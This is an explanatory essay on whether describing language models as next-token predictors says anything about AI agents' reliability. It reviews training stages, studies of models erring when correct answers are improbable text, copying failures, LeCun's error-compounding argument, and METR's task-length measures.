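# Does calling language models next-token predictors tell us how reliable AI agents will be?

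## What it means to call a language model a next-token predictor

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next token, or small piece of text, is. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. An AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it take actions, such as searching files, running code or changing a booking, then read the result and choose what to do next. Companies first train these models to predict text one token at a time, so critics often call them "next-token predictors". Many critics draw conclusions about agents from the phrase, such as that errors must pile up over a long task or that an agent cannot plan. Whether these conclusions follow depends on what the phrase means, and people use it in at least four senses.

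### Tokens, probabilities and the loss

A token is a word or a piece of a word. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) gives the example of "un", "believ" and "able". Developers fix the vocabulary of tokens before training begins, and a simple deterministic program translates text into tokens and back. The model is a function that takes any finite sequence of tokens and outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

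Those next-token probabilities also determine the probability of a whole text, through the chain rule of probability:

p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. Suppose the training text is "The cat sat on the", and the model's input so far is "The cat". The model gives "sat" a probability of 0.5, then "on" 0.25, then "the" 0.8. The three-token continuation therefore has probability 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.1.

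Training lowers the negative logarithm of these probabilities, called the cross-entropy loss. The three losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, which average 0.77. If training adjusts the network so that "on" gets 0.5 instead of 0.25, the average loss falls to 0.54 and the probability of the whole phrase doubles to 0.2. The three original losses add up to 2.30, which is −ln 0.1, the negative logarithm of the phrase's original probability. Lowering the total loss on a document's tokens is therefore the same as raising the probability of the whole document.

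Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, say this equivalence holds only if one ignores the amount of computation required. Their example is a text that begins "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". Anyone can easily produce such a text by first picking two primes and multiplying them. Completing one from left to right requires factoring the number, and nobody knows how to do that efficiently on an ordinary computer for large enough numbers.

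Generating text is a separate process from training. A program draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. This process is autoregressive, meaning that each token depends on everything before it, including the model's own earlier output. During training, the earlier tokens come from the real text instead. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) criticize the use of one name for both processes, since each can go wrong in its own way. Because tokens are drawn at random during generation, an agent using the same model can take a different course each time it starts the same task.

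### What developers do after that

A model that has had only next-token training is called a base model. Companies don't sell base models as assistants, because a base model continues text and may not answer a question it is given. On the internet, a question is often followed by something other than its answer.

Between this stage and the later ones, many developers now add a stage called "midtraining". *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's version, which runs for up to 500 billion tokens. Most of the material is software-engineering data, such as code repositories and discussions of proposed changes, but a tenth is recorded runs of earlier AI agents. Midtraining is still next-token prediction, but the text to predict is no longer only what people wrote on the internet.

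All training after the base model is post-training, and it usually begins with instruction tuning. Developers collect requests paired with good responses and train the model on them with the same cross-entropy loss. They typically compute the loss only on the assistant's side of the exchange. In recordings of agents, the assistant's side includes the commands the agent issued but not the tools' responses. Singhal and colleagues found that also training on the tools' responses made the final model worse.

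Reinforcement learning changes the training objective. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies, and a second network (the reward model) learns to score replies as those people would. Training then pushes the language model towards replies with high scores. Outcome training replaces the learned score with a check on the result, such as whether a program passes its tests. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that such checks are preferable where they exist because noise in a reward model can overwhelm the training signal.

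Next-token training maximises the average of log p(x), where x comes from existing text. Reinforcement learning maximises the average of R(y), where the model itself generates y and R is the reward. In one common method, GRPO, the model makes several attempts at a problem, and training raises the probability of the tokens in the attempts that scored above the group's average and lowers it for the rest. The reward does not depend on whether anyone has ever written anything like y, but developers often add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, so the original text still has some influence.

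Developers now combine these stages in elaborate ways. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate specialist models for mathematics, coding, agent work and instruction following, each with instruction tuning and then GRPO. A single model then learns to match the specialists' token probabilities on text it generates itself, which is a sort of token prediction. For *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), a much smaller model, the share of agent data rose from 5.7% to 68.9% during instruction tuning, and one of the three reinforcement learning stages that followed was specifically for agents.

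### The loop that makes an agent

A language model on its own is a function from tokens to probabilities. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, calls this function "completely passive" and says that we can speak of behaviour only when it is part of a larger system.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes that larger system for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, turns it into tokens, and samples a response from the model. The response may be a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If it is a tool call, the program runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and samples again. One turn can involve hundreds of such calls. When the transcript grows too long for the model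 to process at once, the program replaces it with a summary.

Much of an agent's transcript is text that the model did not write, such as file contents, error messages, and search results. An agent that has made a mistake may read an error message and recover, but a model writing an essay in one pass gets no such message.

The surrounding program, or harness, also affects how well an agent does. Liu reports that GPT-5.5 Pro in its ordinary web interface gave a wrong proof of a problem about algebraic groups, while GPT-5.5 in a harness named Rethlas reached a correct one in 44 minutes. In Rethlas, one copy of the model writes a proof and another copy checks it without access to the first copy's working. A single case proves little, but both set-ups contain a next-token predictor, so that description cannot explain why their results differed.

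### Four readings of one phrase

The phrase "next-token predictor" can describe a model's training objective. In this sense it is true of base models, and it may well have consequences, since a network trained to match trillions of tokens of text could retain some effects of that training.

The phrase "next-token predictor" can describe the form of the output, which is produced one token at a time, each drawn from a probability distribution. This description fits almost every agent in use and rules out no behaviour. Bachmann and Nagarajan give the formal reason. The chain rule splits any distribution over token sequences into next-token probabilities, and a model with exactly those probabilities, sampled one token at a time, reproduces the original distribution.

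*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests airline booking agents on simulated customers. If a passenger asks to change a basic economy ticket, which the airline's rules forbid, a flawless agent declines, offers to cancel and rebook, and does so correctly every time, while a useless one changes the ticket anyway or cancels the wrong flight. Both agents can produce their tool calls one token at a time, and for each there is a set of next-token probabilities that produces exactly that behaviour. The prime-factor example shows that a network of limited size can't produce some of these distributions, but that limit comes from how much computation the network can do, not from the chain rule.

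Some people use "next-token predictor" to describe a model's internal mechanism. They mean that the network only looks up which words tend to follow which, or at least that nothing in it serves any purpose beyond the next token. This is an empirical claim about what training produced, and it does not follow from the training objective. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) identifies three ways next-token training can create an internal feature. In one, the feature helps predict the immediate next token. The other two, "precaching" and "circuit sharing", let later tokens influence what the network computes now, so a model can learn features that don't help predict the next token.

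Lastly, the phrase can summarize a model's whole training history, as in "all they ever did was teach it to predict the next word". That is accurate for base models but false for any current assistant or agent, because these were then trained with reinforcement learning.

Arguments about reliability tend to mix up these claims. They start from the claim about the form of the output, which nobody disputes, but their conclusions would require the claim about mechanism.

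### The dispute

In June 2025 the critic Tyler Austin Harper wrote in *The Atlantic* that language models produce writing by "statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another". The journalist Kelsey Piper replied in *The Argument* with an article titled *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*. Her argument depends on the difference between base models and the products people use. She typed "who was the president in 1880" into the base version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The model continued with an invented history of a president who resigned under fire and had been elected to Congress in 1887. When she told it to answer in iambic pentameter, it continued the text with something about a Mrs. Taylor's letters instead of following the instruction. Today's assistants do follow such instructions, and Piper credits almost all of their intelligent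 behaviour to the training that comes after next-token prediction.

The demonstration counts against the claim about training history, but it supports somewhat less than Piper suggests, because GPT-2 is also tiny and old, as she admits, and a large modern base model would continue the same prompt far more sensibly. She also points out that an assistant can write deliberately surprising text on request, which seems odd for something that can only emit likely words. This doesn't count against the output reading, because surprising text is the likely continuation once a user has asked for it.

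A reader's comment under the article objects that models at every stage predict tokens, that fine-tuning only "shifts the distribution of predictions", and that nearly all the information was already in the base model. The last claim can be tested. If later training only made a model's existing good answers more frequent, the model without that training should catch up when given enough attempts. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) made this comparison on several small models. The models trained with reinforcement learning stayed ahead of their starting points as the number of attempts grew, and this held for three training algorithms. Not all the starting points were strictly base models, since one had already learned from a reasoning model's output. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) found something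 similar with a small network that had to decide whether a string of 50 bits contains an odd or even number of ones. The network did better with next-token training followed by reinforcement learning than with next-token training alone. Its answers also grew longer during the second stage, so it was using more steps to solve the problem.

It is true that this "only shifts the distribution", but reliability is a property of the distribution. Such a shift is the difference between an agent that issues the right command 60% of the time and one that issues it 99.9% of the time.

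Philosophers have asked whether later training changes what a language model is. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) compare two household products. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but it became a toy after children took to it and the maker reworked it with colours and moulds. In their view, WD-40 remains a water displacer, even though many people use it as a lubricant, because the company never reformulated it for that use. They argue that language models are like Play-Doh, since developers go on to optimise them for answering questions and giving advice. This argument is about what to call language models. Play-Doh could be a toy and still clean soot off wallpaper well, and the argument doesn't tell us whether language models likewise keep properties from their original purpose.

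Their other example, which bears more directly on reliability, compares two hypothetical models, one trained on baseball questions and the other on baking advice. Both predict tokens, so that fact doesn't explain why the baseball model does so badly on questions about whisking an egg. They treat Shanahan as a leading proponent of the "just next-token" view, based on some sentences in an earlier paper. Shanahan has since rejected that interpretation. He was concerned about careless use of words like "belief", and he wishes he had written that tasks can be "cast as" next-token prediction rather than "reduced to" it.

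In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that next-token prediction shaped language models but isn't what goes on inside them. He writes that calling a model a next-token predictor "confuses levels of optimization". Evolution shaped humans for survival and reproduction, but a person doing a maths problem is not thinking about reproduction. One level down, many neuroscientists think the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input, and the person doing maths has no sense of doing that either. His example from AI is a study by an Anthropic team of how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The task is literally next-token prediction, but the team found that the network does it by rotating helical curves in a six-dimensional space to compare quantities.

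Alexander acknowledges that the comparison with evolution is slightly off, because evolution's proper counterpart is the AI company, not next-token prediction. Even so, we cannot infer a system's mechanism from the objective that shaped it. But evolution did influence what people crave and fear, and Alexander accepts that a model's training history likewise gives it particular strengths and weaknesses. His argument therefore refutes the inference that a model trained to predict text cannot reason, but such training could still make the model worse at some identifiable things.

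*On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) presents the best version of the sceptical case that avoids this mistake. A model has a finite vocabulary and can take in at most L tokens, so one can treat it as a Markov process, a system whose next state depends only on its present state. Here the state is the last L tokens. For such a system to count as logical, Højer argues, rewording the input without changing its logic should barely change the output probabilities, and the model should give a probability close to 1 to any conclusion that follows from the input by a valid rule. The training loss requires neither, because it measures only how well the model matches the data. Whatever consistency the model has therefore comes from regularities in the data and isn't guaranteed to extend to the next case.

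The Markov part of this argument is weaker than it seems. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context window of 100,000 tokens has 10^500,000 possible states, and each state contains everything in the agent's current context. The next state of a laptop running a proof checker also depends only on its present state, and that doesn't make it illogical. The point about the loss is more serious, and it still applies after post-training, because outcome training rewards right answers on the training problems but doesn't guarantee right answers on others.

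Calling a language model a next-token predictor suggests that agents will sometimes change their answers when only the wording changes, which we can measure. But decades of psychology have shown that people do this too, so it would not distinguish next-token predictors from people. Also, an agent with "no guarantee" of reliability might fail at one task in two or one in a million. Someone deciding whether to let an agent handle refunds needs to know how often it fails.

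### Reliability, and a test for descriptions

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows its definition of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. It defines a reliable agent as one that gives the same results when it repeats a task, keeps working when conditions change slightly, signals when it is likely to fail, and does limited harm when it fails. The paper stresses that an average success rate measures none of these properties.

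Suppose two agents attempt the same ten tasks, and each succeeds 80% of the time. The steady agent always solves the same eight tasks and fails the other two. The erratic agent has an 80% chance of success on every attempt at every task. To tell them apart, Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds on all of k separate attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. The steady agent's pass^5 is 80%, while the erratic agent's is 0.8^5, or about 33%. An older, similarly named measure, pass@k, counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds.

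| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| pass^5 (all five attempts succeed) | 80% | 33% |
| pass@5 (at least one of five succeeds) | 80% | 99.97% |
| Outcome consistency, as Rabanser and colleagues define it | 1.00 | 0.36 |

The last row averages (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task, so it is highest when the agent either always succeeds or always fails on each task. Which agent is better depends on the job. The erratic agent, given five tries, is better for a hard proof that a computer can check. For airline bookings the steady agent is better, because the company can learn which two kinds of request to send to a human, whereas somebody would have to check everything the erratic agent did. None of these figures measures how bad the failures are, so Rabanser and colleagues score safety separately.

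Both agents are next-token predictors, and we can suppose they are in all four senses. The label alone is therefore no reason to expect the erratic one. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses the term "Redescription Fallacy" for inferring "it cannot have this ability" from "its operations are merely next-token predictions". One of its objections is that framing claims this way makes them untestable.

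A description of a system is informative if it leads to a specific prediction that rival descriptions do not, and the prediction holds. "Agents will make mistakes on difficult tasks" is true but fails this test, because anyone who thinks of an agent as an imperfect problem solver expects the same. A better candidate comes from the training objective. A model that learned by matching text might do worse when the right answer is an unlikely string of words, even if the task is otherwise easy. Someone who thinks of the model simply as a problem solver would expect it to do well on an easy task whatever the answer looks like.

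## Do models do worse when the correct answer is unlikely text?

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested this prediction on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They derived it with a method from cognitive science that they call the teleological approach, in which researchers look for a system's strengths and weaknesses by asking what problem shaped it. One of their examples is Clark's nutcracker, a bird that buries thousands of seeds a year and digs them up months later. It does better on tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, a relative that relies much less on stored seeds. The method also finds defects, such as back pain in humans, who walk on two legs with a body plan that evolved for walking on four.

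Because language models learn mainly by predicting internet text, McCoy and colleagues expected the models' performance to depend partly on how common the text is. They predicted that models would do worse when the correct answer is improbable text, even on tasks where a mechanical procedure gives the answer. They also predicted that models would do worse on rare tasks than on equally complex common ones, and that improbable input would hurt performance less than an improbable answer. These predictions are about relative performance, so a model that can succeed in both of the cases being compared doesn't refute them.

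The prediction uses "next-token predictor" in the sense of a training objective.

### How probability affects a task with one right answer

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Rot-13 shifts by 13 places, and people on internet forums use it to hide spoilers. Each coded message has exactly one correct decoding, so a likely sentence should be no easier to decode than an unlikely one.

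The argument that it will matter anyway uses Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right, the likelihood, measures how well a candidate output accounts for the input. The second, the prior, is how probable that output is as text. If a model's knowledge of the cipher were perfect, the likelihood would be zero for every decoding except the correct one, and the prior wouldn't affect the answer. But a neural network's estimates are rarely perfect, so wrong decodings keep a little likelihood, and a large prior can make one of them score higher than the correct one.

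One of the test sentences ended "building a bridge of their owl". In rot-13, "owl" becomes "bjy" and "own" becomes "bja", which differ by one letter. Suppose a model gives "bjy" a likelihood of 0.95 if the original word is "owl" and 0.01 if it is "own", and that "own" is a thousand times more probable after "a bridge of their". The odds are then 1,000 × 0.01 to 0.95, or about 10 to 1 in favour of the wrong word. If the model were equally uncertain about how to decode "bja", it would favour the correct word, "own", by 95,000 to 1. If the likelihood of 0.01 fell to one in a million, the model would get "owl" right 99.9% of the time. The probability of the text therefore affects the answer less when the model is more certain how to decode the cipher.

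GPT-4 did write "own". It also turned "collaborate with otters" into "collaborate with others" and "a very beige responsibility" into "a very big responsibility".

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) classes McCoy and colleagues' argument as "computational-level" analysis, which describes the problem a system solves and leaves open how it solves it. They don't claim that a network computes a likelihood and a prior. The argument also doesn't depend on the tokens coming one after another. In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), an expanded version of the study, McCoy, Yao and colleagues accept that any system that models the distribution of text would probably favour probable outputs, and that any statistical learner would probably do better on common tasks. So the experiments can support the claim that training on text affects how models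 behave, but they can't show that predicting the *next* token causes those effects.

### The results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

The study used eleven tasks, including ciphers, counting, sorting and Pig Latin. For the tasks on sentences, the team took 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They had another language model swap in unlikely but grammatical words, which gave "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" They then shuffled those words to make the least probable set, with sentences like "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" The models being tested had to answer without writing out any working.

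| Task | GPT-4, probable answer | GPT-4, improbable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a rot-13 message | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Decode Pig Latin | 83% | 28% |
| Swap each article with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
| Join the first letters of seven words | 76% | 67% |

Scoring whole sentences makes the effect look larger than it is for a single word, because one wrong word makes the whole sentence count as wrong. If errors were independent in a ten-word sentence, accuracies of 51% and 13% would mean that GPT-4 got about 93% and 82% of the words right. In the article-swapping task, the input and the answer overlap so much that the team could not cleanly separate their effects, although follow-up experiments suggested that the effect came from the answer.

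The frequency of the task mattered at least as much. GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of one letter and 76% with a shift of three, the one Julius Caesar used, but only 2% with a shift of two. This is evidence for the training-objective view, because we would expect an imperfect problem solver to find all three shifts about equally hard. GPT-4 also translated 42% of sentences correctly into the most common version of Pig Latin but 23% into a rare one, although the two versions differ only in the syllable they add to words that begin with a vowel.

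Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4 scored 80% when sorting alphabetically but 32% in reverse. Sorting numbers served as a control, because ascending and descending order are about equally common. GPT-4 scored 82% on ascending order and 80% on descending, so sorting backwards is evidently not hard in itself.

The expanded version of the study added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0, and the pattern mostly held. However, the probability of the answer had no significant effect on Claude 3's accuracy on acronyms, and Claude 3 could also decode some of the rare ciphers. Gemini 1.0 scored zero on the cipher for both likely and unlikely answers, so its scores can't show whether probability mattered.

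People sometimes do this too. Many readers will have first read "a bridge of their owl" as "a bridge of their own". McCoy and colleagues cite an experiment in which people read "The mother gave the candle the daughter" as though the daughter received the candle. They suspect that people following a mechanical procedure can suppress this habit better than models can, but they didn't test people on the same tasks.

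### A model trained to reason

All of these models answered without working through the problem first. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested it on some of the same tasks in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*.

On the cipher, o1-preview's accuracy rose from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It did far better than GPT-4 overall, but its gap in accuracy between likely and unlikely answers was no smaller than GPT-4's.

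On the original test sets, however, o1-preview did about as well on the rare version of each task as on the common one. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words correctly 99.9% of the time, compared with only 3% for GPT-4. But it used far more "thinking tokens", the tokens in its hidden chain of thought, for second letters than for first letters. It also used more of them for improbable answers in all four tasks that tested this. Some of the extra difficulty therefore led to more work instead of more errors. The extra work takes a company's time and money but doesn't give its customers wrong answers.

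Scores near 100% can hide a difference, so the team made two of the tasks harder. When every word in the list began with "i", o1-preview sorted better in alphabetical order than in reverse. When the hidden sentences were improbable, it decoded rot-13 better than rot-12. A researcher can keep raising the difficulty until some gap appears, but these results still tested the theory, because the rarer tasks, reverse sorting and rot-12, could have turned out easier.

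In 2023 McCoy and colleagues set instruction tuning aside, reasoning that next-token prediction takes up much more of training and so probably shapes a model more. After the o1-preview results, they concluded that a full analysis must consider "all types of optimization" applied to a system. This is sensible, but it makes the theory harder to use. Under the theory, reinforcement learning for reasoning should lead to good performance on mechanical tasks and next-token training should make a model lean towards probable text, but only measurement can show how large each effect is.

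### Newer models and code

Nobody appears to have rerun these experiments on a model from 2025 or 2026, so the newest direct test is more than two years old. It tested OpenAI's first reasoning model, and the 47% may not apply to current agents.

*EsoLang-Bench* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 80 programming problems. The best models solved all of them in Python and JavaScript. In deliberately odd languages that hardly anyone uses, the best result was 11.2%, in Befunge-98.

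This comparison is a much less clean test of task frequency than the one between Pig Latin variants, although the effect looks huge. The Python scores show that the problems are solvable, but Befunge-98, in which a program is laid out on a grid and can run in any direction, may also be harder to write than Python. Rarity doesn't explain the ranking of the odd languages either. The models did best in Befunge-98, but according to *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026), public code contains roughly ten times as many files in Brainfuck, another of these languages, as in Befunge-98.

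The metaprogramming in that title means writing a program that writes the program. An agent that can run code, unlike the GPT-4 in these experiments, can do something similar by turning a rare task into a common one. Decoding rot-12 by hand is unusual, but writing a short Python script that shifts letters is routine, and the script works equally well for "own" and "owl". In informal tests, McCoy and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4 with code execution could do much better on their tasks. They count this in favour of their theory, because a Python script's accuracy doesn't depend on how likely the sentence is. The weakness may therefore largely disappear in an agent that can run code, even if the model alone has it.

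### Account numbers and unusual rules

Even when an agent uses code, it still has to copy the coded message into its script, or a customer's account number into a tool call, by writing out the characters itself. An account number is improbable text, so the theory seems to imply that the agent is more likely to miscopy it.

When models copy numbers of ordinary length, the improbability of the text probably makes little difference. *Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that frontier models copy random strings of letters almost flawlessly, though it didn't test digits. Random letters are about as improbable as text can be. This result can fit the Bayesian argument, because a model can copy by finding where the last few characters occurred earlier and writing whatever came next. In a random string those few characters usually occur only once, so there is hardly any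 uncertainty about what comes next and the prior has little influence.

The same models fail on long, repetitive strings, which are much more predictable. When Guo and colleagues gave them long runs of a single letter, the models sometimes stopped early or carried on far too long. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro copy strings made of two symbols and turn readings from simulated physics experiments into a Python list. Accuracy often fell well below 50% on the longer inputs, and it fell steadily as the strings became more repetitive.

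Both teams trace the failure to how the network represents position. When the same few characters occur in fifty places, the model can't find its place by matching them. Wen and colleagues built a 1.4-billion-parameter model that gives each token a row and a column, like a cell in a spreadsheet, and fine-tuned it on copying. It copied one difficult kind of string almost perfectly. Qwen3-8B, a larger model with the usual one-dimensional positions, still failed after the same fine-tuning. Both models had learned from next-token prediction, so the training objective can't explain the difference.

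*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) found that when data contains more than a few hundred repeated items, the copy a model puts into a tool call is "silently wrong". It recommends that agents pass a reference to the stored data, such as a file name, instead of retyping the contents.

The theory is more worrying when the correct text is *almost* the same as something common. McCoy and colleagues cite earlier work in which models asked to repeat a sentence with a typo often corrected it. Such corrections are usually welcome, but it would be a serious fault if an agent emailing an invoice silently changed "micheal" to "michael" in the recipient's address.

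Models may also make mistakes when a task reverses a common rule, because the answer under the usual rule is more probable. In another study that McCoy and colleagues cite, models worked out the results of Python programs less accurately when told to assume that Python numbers list items from one rather than zero. Later training does not reliably fix this. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) replaced a logical or mathematical rule in each of a set of standard problems with an invented one, and found that fine-tuned models tended strongly to ignore the new rule and rely on what they had memorised.

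*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) reports 79.6% accuracy overall on questions about the effects of public policies, but only 39% on a case about fines at daycare centres, where the finding is counterintuitive. This is weaker evidence for the theory because the questions test beliefs about the world, and many people would also get the daycare question wrong.

None of these studies measures how often a current agent makes mistakes when applying an unusual rule, such as an odd refund policy. If current agents behave like o1-preview, they will mostly follow a simple reversed rule but make more mistakes when the case is also difficult in other ways.

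These mistakes would be hard to catch because they tend to look more normal than the right answer. A person checking the output is more likely to question "owl" than "own". GPT-4's own difficulty ratings didn't reveal its mistakes either. When McCoy and colleagues asked it to rate the difficulty of fifteen questions it had just got wrong, it gave each a 1 out of 10. Ordinary testing can also miss the problem, since a test set drawn from everyday text contains few improbable answers. A company that tests its refund agent on last year's requests will mostly cover common cases, and would have to add cases where the correct answer looks like a mistake.

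## Do errors accumulate until long tasks fail?

An agent that works for hours may write hundreds of thousands of tokens. Even if each one is almost certainly right, a mistake becomes nearly inevitable in a long enough output. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, has turned this worry into a short mathematical argument against language models.

In this argument, "next-token predictor" describes the form of the output, meaning that the model writes one token after another and can't take one back. The term doesn't describe how the model learned or what happens inside it.

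### LeCun's formula

LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a set of lecture slides, pictures all possible token sequences as a tree, with the correct answers as a smaller tree inside it. Let e be the probability that any given token takes the model outside the correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 1%, the chance of success halves about every 69 tokens and falls to about 0.004% at 1,000 tokens. If e is 0.1%, the chance halves about every 693 tokens, roughly a page of text, and is still about 37% at 1,000.

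LeCun concludes in the slides that autoregressive models "are doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He accepts that developers can shrink e, but under the formula, halving e only doubles the length a model can manage. In a Twitter thread transcribed on a Japanese wiki page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("Autoregressive LLMs always make mistakes"), he writes that training can mitigate the problem but can't eliminate it.

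*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists three assumptions behind the formula: e is the same at every position, errors are independent, and nothing can repair an error. According to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025), LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman. His slides for a New York University seminar in September 2025, as quoted by the marketing news site PPC Land, add "assuming independence of errors" to the formula but keep the conclusion.

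LeCun raised a different main objection in a later debate with Adam Brown of Google DeepMind. According to The Decoder, he argued that predicting tokens works for language because a dictionary is finite, but fails for the physical world because it is continuous. That may be a good reason to doubt that language models can control robots, but it doesn't imply that a coding agent will fail more often in its tenth hour than in its first.

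### Independence matters less than repair

The argument that errors accumulate until long tasks fail does not require errors to be independent. By the chain rule, the chance of writing n tokens without any error is the product of each token's chance of being right given that all the earlier ones were. If one mistake makes further mistakes more likely, this product doesn't change, because the first mistake already made the answer wrong.

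The formula does assume that the chance of a *first* mistake stays above some minimum as the answer gets longer. Suppose instead that it is 1% at the first token, a quarter of that at the second, a ninth at the third, and so on. An answer of any length would then have about a 98% chance of being correct. Something like this could happen in a mathematical proof where the model chooses the approach in the opening lines and the rest is routine.

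LeCun's formula predicts that long tasks will fail mainly because it assumes that nothing can repair an error. Miranda suggests comparing it with a model in which an agent moves back and forth between two states, on course and off course. Suppose an agent on course has a 1% chance of making an error at each step, and an agent off course has a 50% chance of repairing it at each step. In the long run, the agent goes off course as often as it returns, so 0.01 times the share of time on course equals 0.5 times the share off course. The agent is therefore on course 0.5/0.51, or about 98%, of the time. The probability of being on course gets close to this level within a few steps and stays there, whether the task has a hundred steps or a million.

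Some errors are permanent. An agent can correct a line of code, but it can't unsend an email or restore a file that had no backup. If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps and one error in 100 is permanent, the chance of a permanent error is 0.01% per step, and about 90% of 1,000-step runs will have no permanent errors.

| Steps | No error can be repaired: chance of success | Every error can be repaired: chance of being on course | One error in 100 is permanent: chance of escaping one |
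|---|---|---|---|
| 69 | 50% | 98% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 98% | 90% |
| 10,000 | practically zero | 98% | 37% |

The chance of success in the last column still falls exponentially, so LeCun is right that a process with any constant rate of permanent errors must eventually fail. But the chance of success now halves every 6,900 steps instead of every 69, even though the agent makes ordinary errors just as often.

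LeCun could reply that a slip the model later corrects never took it outside the tree of correct answers. If a model writes a wrong sum and fixes it two lines later, the full text still leads to a correct answer. On that definition, e covers only errors the model never recovers from, and the formula is close to true by definition. But then we can't estimate e from the ordinary mistakes we see models make, and we have no reason to think it is anywhere near 1%. The argument sounds strong because it uses the rate of ordinary slips as the value of e, even though e is defined to count only permanent errors.

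There is also direct evidence against applying the formula to everything a model writes. OpenAI's o1-preview writes thousands of tokens of working before it answers, and it did far better than GPT-4 on the ciphers in the previous section. The formula implies that a model that writes so much working should do worse than one that answers at once. But the working can contain false starts as long as the final answer is right.

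An agent has even more chances to repair its errors, since it can run tests and read error messages. LeCun's proposed redesign would also depend on feedback. It would use a "world model" to predict the results of possible actions, then choose the sequence of actions that best meets its objective. His slides describe this as identical to model predictive control, an engineering method in which a controller plans several steps ahead and plans again after each new measurement. Such a system also applies its model repeatedly to its own predictions, so its errors could compound too without new measurements. An agent built on a language model gets new measurements from its tools, in the form of test results and error messages.

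None of this shows how many errors agents repair in practice. Miranda treats that as an open question and proposes fitting both models to data on agents' success at tasks of different lengths.

### METR's time horizons

The largest body of data on success and task length comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's main measure, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an agent has a 50% chance of completing.

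METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and usually takes the average time of those who succeed as the length of the task. It then has an agent attempt each task several times, currently six, and fits a curve of the agent's chance of success against the logarithm of human time. The agent's time horizon is the human time at which this curve crosses 50%, not how long the agent itself works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

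METR's typical long task is like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem. If errors do accumulate, they should do so in tasks like this. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when METR introduced the measure in March 2025, had a horizon of 59 minutes. GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes that August. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take that number literally, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks.

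In November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), using a suite with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in *The Information* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

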